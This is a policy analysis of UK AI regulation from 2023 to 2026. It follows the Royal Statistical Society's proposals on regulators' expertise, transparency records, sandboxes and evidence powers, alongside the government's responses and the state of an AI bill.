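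Officials understood the problem that arises when one business buys AI from another. DSIT's response includes a fictional case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool and rejects an applicant, Ms Smith. The tool's maker built it on a foreign company's model trained on biased employment records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, although the companies behind the tool were better placed to prevent the discrimination. Over half of respondents considered existing routes to redress inadequate, and some wanted an AI ombudsman. DSIT promised to analyse liability and redress further, but did not promise a new right for people like Ms Smith.

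Departments were slow to publish ATRS records at first. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* counted only 59 and observed that a mandate alone does not bring immediate action. In December 2024, ten months after announcing the rule, the UK government set out which organisations and tools it covered in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Publication then sped up. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 26 new records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies. One describes a tool that predicts which garages may be breaking the rules on MOT tests, the annual vehicle safety check, to help inspectors decide which to visit.

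The total passed 70 in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article written after 2025, put it at 125. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March of that year.

This is real progress, but the target was narrow. It excluded arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers, although the technology minister Ian Murray said in *Public Sector* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, that they must comply too. A list fixed in March 2025 also goes out of date, since departments were using a growing number of AI tools by February 2026, as Murray told Parliament that month in *Government Departments* (2026). Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public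 sector bodies*, departments may withhold information that would harm someone's commercial interests, so some details of models bought from suppliers may stay secret.

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records improved public understanding and trust. The user testing that the Society had wanted had a similar aim, but the service describes its work as an analysis of published records, which differs from asking members of the public what they understood.

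### The letter of August 2026

The Royal Statistical Society was more direct about data in its letter of 3 August 2026 to the Minister for AI. It called data quality, access, governance and stewardship "fundamental to both AI innovation and effective AI regulation". The government had recently reorganised its departments, and the Society asked the minister to keep AI and data policy closely aligned. The letter did not define data quality or propose a standard for it.

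The letter's recommendation on evidence reached further into the private sector than the ATRS does. The Society wanted regulators to have the power to require evidence about AI systems in high-impact settings, including their accuracy, bias and performance across different groups. A financial regulator with this power could demand the figures for groups A and B from the bank, even if the public never saw them. The bank would first have to know which applicants belonged to each group, and the Society did not say how firms that had never collected this data should obtain it.

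## Who should regulate AI, and with what expertise

In June 2023, the Royal Statistical Society doubted that the white paper would give regulators the expertise they need or make their approaches consistent. A regulator that demands a bank's error rates, for example, needs staff who can tell whether the figures are sound, and it helps if other regulators ask for such figures in the same way. The Society wrote that splitting the work among existing regulators "does not meet the scale of the challenge" and would not help businesses to act effectively. It said AI was changing so fast that some regulators would inevitably lag behind others.

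Suppose a company sells lenders, employers and clinics the same software for scoring people on recorded interviews, and each type of customer answers to a different regulator. If one regulator updates its guidance on fairness this year and another takes three years, the company has to meet two standards with one product, and the people the software scores get different protection depending on who bought it.

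The Society proposed central leadership to look ahead for new developments and set out one clear framework for every sector, which sector regulators would still apply. Some other respondents wanted more. The Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, joined 29 other individuals and organisations in calling for a new specialist regulator with oversight of all AI and the power to audit public authorities' automated tools. The charity had found more than forty such tools in areas including immigration, welfare and policing, and it expected the gaps in existing regulation to remain under the white paper's framework.

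The Royal Statistical Society was worried about regulators acting inconsistently, while the charity was worried about people who had no suitable regulator to turn to. A common framework helps with inconsistency but does little for someone whose case falls outside every regulator's remit. In September 2023 the Society moved part of the way towards the charity's position, telling the Lords that the ideal was to combine specialist regulators with "a centralised body with technical and practical expertise". It did not say whether this body would have its own powers or only give advice.

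### Coordination from inside government

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded in February 2024 by building the central functions in-house. It had recruited a team to monitor AI risks across the economy, and planned a register of those risks and a steering committee of officials and regulators. It also published guidance on applying the five principles. The number of people in the department working on AI grew from about 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of the year, including the AI Safety Institute's staff.

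Nearly all respondents agreed that government was best placed to provide oversight. The Society was among the few that did not, because ministers had already given some of this work to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that, according to the Society, had been unable to deliver it. The Society thought the task was "very much more difficult than has been anticipated". In its response to the consultation, DSIT renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and described its job as developing tools and techniques for responsible use, but did not discuss why coordination might go better this time.

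A steering committee can help regulators share what they know, but it cannot make a slow regulator catch up. Regulators had told DSIT that the central function should not infringe on their independence, and they had good reason, since independence stops a minister from protecting a favoured company. The Society never explained how central leadership would speed up a slow regulator without weakening that independence, and this is the least developed part of its proposal.

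### Trustworthy regulators and the duty to have regard

The consultation asked whether a legal duty to have due regard to the five principles would strengthen regulators' mandates. The Society did not give a clear yes or no. It replied that regulators should be honest, competent and reliable, drawing on Onora O'Neill's account of trustworthiness. It considered honesty obviously necessary and thought central support could help with competence. It thought reliability was harder, because it depends on commitment when a case is complex and money is at stake. For instance, a regulator might act quickly against a small firm's crude chatbot but hesitate over a large bank's profitable lending model that few of its own staff understand.

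The Society thought leadership would do more than a different law to supply that commitment. It also wanted checks and balances, enforced through audits of high-risk projects. It was probably right about the limits of the duty, because a regulator can consider the principles, record that it has done so and still lack the skill or the will to act. But a statute stays in force until Parliament repeals it, while leadership can disappear when ministers change, and Britain has changed prime minister twice since the Society wrote.

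Over half of respondents agreed that the duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, although nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. DSIT decided not to introduce the duty yet because it thought a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" while the framework was new. It still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, and said the plans it had requested from regulators would inform its decision.

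The Society wanted Parliament to hold regulators to account for how they applied the principles. It admitted that select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who scrutinise policy, would first need to develop considerable expertise, and offered to help train parliamentary staff. In its last general comment, which also mentioned Parliament, the Society said it expected regulators to use AI themselves, especially to monitor firms and assess risks, but could not see who would oversee that use.

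If a regulator trains a model on past inspections to choose whom to inspect next, the model could repeat the inspectors' mistakes, just as a lending model can repeat a bank's. DSIT's summary of general comments does not mention regulators' own use of AI. DSIT's plans for 2024 also included nothing to strengthen Parliament's expertise.

### The pooled team and the £10 million

The white paper proposed a team of AI experts that regulators could share. The Society called this pragmatic but doubted that the government could staff it well, given the enormous demand for technically capable people. It also asked for expert groups that included people working at the forefront of the field.

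In September 2023 the Society asked for more data scientists inside the regulators. It told the Lords that many smaller or specialised regulators employed few of them, and gave as examples the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. It said regulators should learn from people in industry as well as from academics and public servants. It also wanted more money for regulators with new powers. The communications regulator Ofcom had received an extra £50 million because of the Online Safety Bill, but regulators seemed to be taking on AI without extra funding.

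Regulators' answers to the consultation back up this concern. Over a quarter of those who answered the question about support asked for help with technical expertise, and some said they struggled to compete with private companies for skilled staff. Two also said their legal powers over AI were unclear.

Over three quarters of respondents thought the pooled team would be the most effective way to fill gaps in skills, but DSIT dropped it and announced £10 million for regulators to develop their own skills and tools. It explained that regulators had asked for support that was specific to their fields and respected their independence. The Society had objected to the team on different grounds, but the result was close to what it requested in September.

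A small regulator may not have enough work for a full-time machine learning specialist, and may not be able to pay one, so it makes sense for regulators to share a pool of specialists. However, a shared specialist may know little about how a hospital or a school works, and several regulators may need the same person at once. The better arrangement is probably a shared pool plus a few in-house staff at every regulator who know enough to ask the specialists the right questions.

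The £10 million was small for either purpose. DSIT asked 14 bodies to publish updates on their approach to AI by 30 April 2024. An equal split would have given each about £700,000, and the total was a fifth of what the Society said Ofcom alone had gained from the Online Safety Bill. DSIT wanted the updates to compare each regulator's current ability to deal with AI with what it needed. The request was useful, but a regulator might stress its weaknesses to get more money or play them down to defend its record.

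### A unit of open source developers

The Society argued that government needed outside experts, mainly because it had been slow to see the importance of large language models. The Society said its comments on the AI Roadmap, an earlier plan for British AI, had urged investment in open source software, whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. It described open source development as "precisely the resource" needed to build language models.

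In its June 2023 submission, the Society dated this advice to 2021. In its September evidence, it dated the advice to 2020 and claimed that it had already called scaling up language models the most pressing challenge for the British AI industry. Both accounts are the Society's own. Even if the second is accurate, one good prediction does not show that outside experts generally predict better than officials, because nobody has counted the predictions that failed.

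The Society proposed a government-funded unit of developers who would work on open source projects of strategic importance, take on interns and help British organisations use the results. In September it put the cost at £250 million over three years, which also covered computing power, new datasets and a fund, modelled on two German ones, for projects outside government. It thought £50 million a year would allow good progress, since the computing power to train a reasonable language model cost around £20 million. A further £100 million over the three years would let Britain use models five times larger than it could at the time.

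The case for public money was reasonable. Private firms tend to underfund open source software and shared evaluation methods, and the Society feared that a few large American companies would capture most of the value from AI. But the request was 25 times the price of the evaluation centre. The Society had doubted that government could recruit enough experts for the pooled team, yet it did not explain why a unit of AI developers, who are also in demand, would be easier to staff.

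The government did not take up the idea of a developers' unit, which does not appear in DSIT's programme for 2024. DSIT's response discusses open source mainly in terms of whether companies should release powerful models openly. DSIT thought that openness had generally helped innovation and accountability but could make misuse easier. The government did fund computing power, committing over £1.5 billion to public supercomputers in 2023. This was far more than the Society asked for, although it was not specifically for open source work.

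### An advisory hub instead of a sandbox

The Society also wanted a central sandbox. It warned that separate sandboxes under individual regulators could fragment the system, and suggested that the Cabinet Office might coordinate them. It thought sandboxes would be especially useful for products that lead to important decisions or that would run at scale with little human oversight. It proposed consulting the public on the entry criteria and limiting entry so that admission would amount to an endorsement of some aspect of a product. The endorsement would give firms a strong incentive to apply, but customers might mistake permission to test a product for proof that it worked.

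A large majority of respondents supported sandboxes, and the most popular models involved several regulators. DSIT instead funded a pilot advisory service, the AI and Digital Hub, run by the regulators for communications, competition, data protection and financial services. A firm with an AI tool for comparing loans could ask the hub which rules applied and get one coordinated answer, but could not use the hub to test the tool on real customers under supervision. DSIT promised to publish anonymised case studies for other firms, but ruled out product accreditation during the pilot.

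The hub worked across the boundaries between regulators, as the Society wanted, and was probably cheaper and quicker to set up than a sandbox. But the Society had wanted sandboxes to follow a product from the first idea to preparation for regulatory approval, and the hub's legal advice produces no evidence of how well a product works.

### From Garrett's welcome to the 2026 report

Andrew Garrett, then the Society's president, welcomed the government's response in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*. He praised the request for updates from regulators and called for consistency between the "key regulators" and those that followed. He also said that government could not rely only on large technology companies for input, and that the AI Safety Institute should involve statisticians and data scientists. He did not mention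 the open source unit, Parliament or the missing sandbox in this short statement.

Another expert, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, thought the response lacked urgency and predicted that legal obligations on AI providers were a couple of years away.

On 8 July 2026 the Royal Statistical Society published *AI regulation needs statistics*. It was noticeably friendlier to the government's design than the Society had been 18 months earlier, when it suggested a statutory body responsible for all AI in the UK. The Society declined to judge between Britain's approach and the European Union's more centralised AI Act, and said the British model reflected "a sensible intuition" that AI carries different risks in different sectors. The report examined how well regulation by sector was working in three fields.

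| Field | Uses of AI | Existing oversight | Gap the Society identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health research | Finding patterns in patient data | Data protection, research, medicines and NHS bodies | None is responsible for judging how reliably AI behaves in research |
| Schools | Lesson planning, marking, tutoring | Ofsted and the exams regulator, Ofqual | Neither has an explicit mandate to assess the reliability of AI tools |
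| Financial advice | Budgeting, choosing products | Financial Conduct Authority | Rules focus on the advice and less on the tools that produce it |

The Society was concerned about anonymity in health research. Removing names may not protect a patient if an AI system can pick out a rare combination of age, illness and genes, especially when researchers link datasets. The risk changes as models improve, so a check that was adequate five years ago may not be now. AI can also make research harder to repeat, so the Society wanted researchers to measure how far their results change under slightly different conditions.

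The schools case is the strongest argument for central responsibility. An AI tutor uses a few answers to estimate what a pupil understands and select the next lesson. If the first estimate is wrong, later lessons can make the misunderstanding worse. The government has backed introducing such tutors, but the Society found no regulator in England responsible for checking them. Better coordination between Ofsted and Ofqual would not help if neither had that responsibility.

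In finance, the Society looked at "targeted support", in which firms make recommendations to groups of people with similar characteristics. A recommendation that suits the typical member of a group can serve someone with an irregular income badly. The Society asked for clearer guidance on what firms should check before they buy an AI system. It did not want the Financial Conduct Authority to examine every system that firms use, which would be impractical.

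The Society made five recommendations:

- One part of government should find uses of AI that no regulator covers, assign them to a regulator and check regularly that it has the necessary skills.
- Evaluations should reflect how people use a system in practice, with new research on methods and an official guidance manual for the public sector.
- Regulators should be able to make firms generate evidence about high-risk systems.
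- Regulators should build up their statistical skills.
- Regulators should give organisations guidance on evaluating the AI systems they use.

The first recommendation is awkward for the government. In 2024 DSIT said its risk team would help identify risks that fell between regulators' remits, and promised to review gaps in their powers. But in 2026 the Society wrote that no part of government had a specific remit to find such gaps systematically. The Society did not discuss the earlier promises, so the work may have lapsed or continued without anyone having the authority to assign a gap to a regulator. Either way, a named office with a defined task is a more practical proposal than the Society's general call for leadership in 2023.

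The Society called the need for skills urgent and suggested dedicated statistical teams within regulators or "shared pools of specialist expertise". Such pools would closely resemble the team whose staffing it had doubted in 2023. The report does not count the statisticians whom regulators employ or assess the £10 million programme, so it is good evidence that the Society still saw a shortage but not that the programme had failed.

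The Royal Statistical Society said in *RSS launches report on role of statistics in AI regulation* that it would use the report to start discussions with government and regulators. In its August letter to the Minister for AI, the Society repeated the request for powers to require evidence.

### No AI bill yet

Those powers would probably need legislation, and the government has no timetable for an AI bill. The Open Rights Group's petition *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* says that Labour promised in its manifesto to regulate AI but that Keir Starmer then put growth first. In October 2026, after Andy Burnham had succeeded Starmer, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

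In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In its reply of 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, much as its predecessor had in the white paper.

On 30 November, Burnham set out the government's priorities to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) describes a plan for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and beneficial use. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This gives AI policy leadership from the top of government,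 but the statement was mostly about the most advanced models and cyber attacks, and it did not settle who should check an AI tutor in a school.

Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, Business Quarter reported. He hopes to secure an international compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that some safeguards might be necessary sooner. Agreement will be difficult, because hours before Burnham proposed a single set of global principles at the United Nations in September, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

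Parliament would not need anyone else's agreement to make an existing regulator responsible for the gaps the Society found in schools and health research, where the users are British. The case for waiting is much stronger with the largest developers, because they are American or Chinese and British law alone has limited influence over them.
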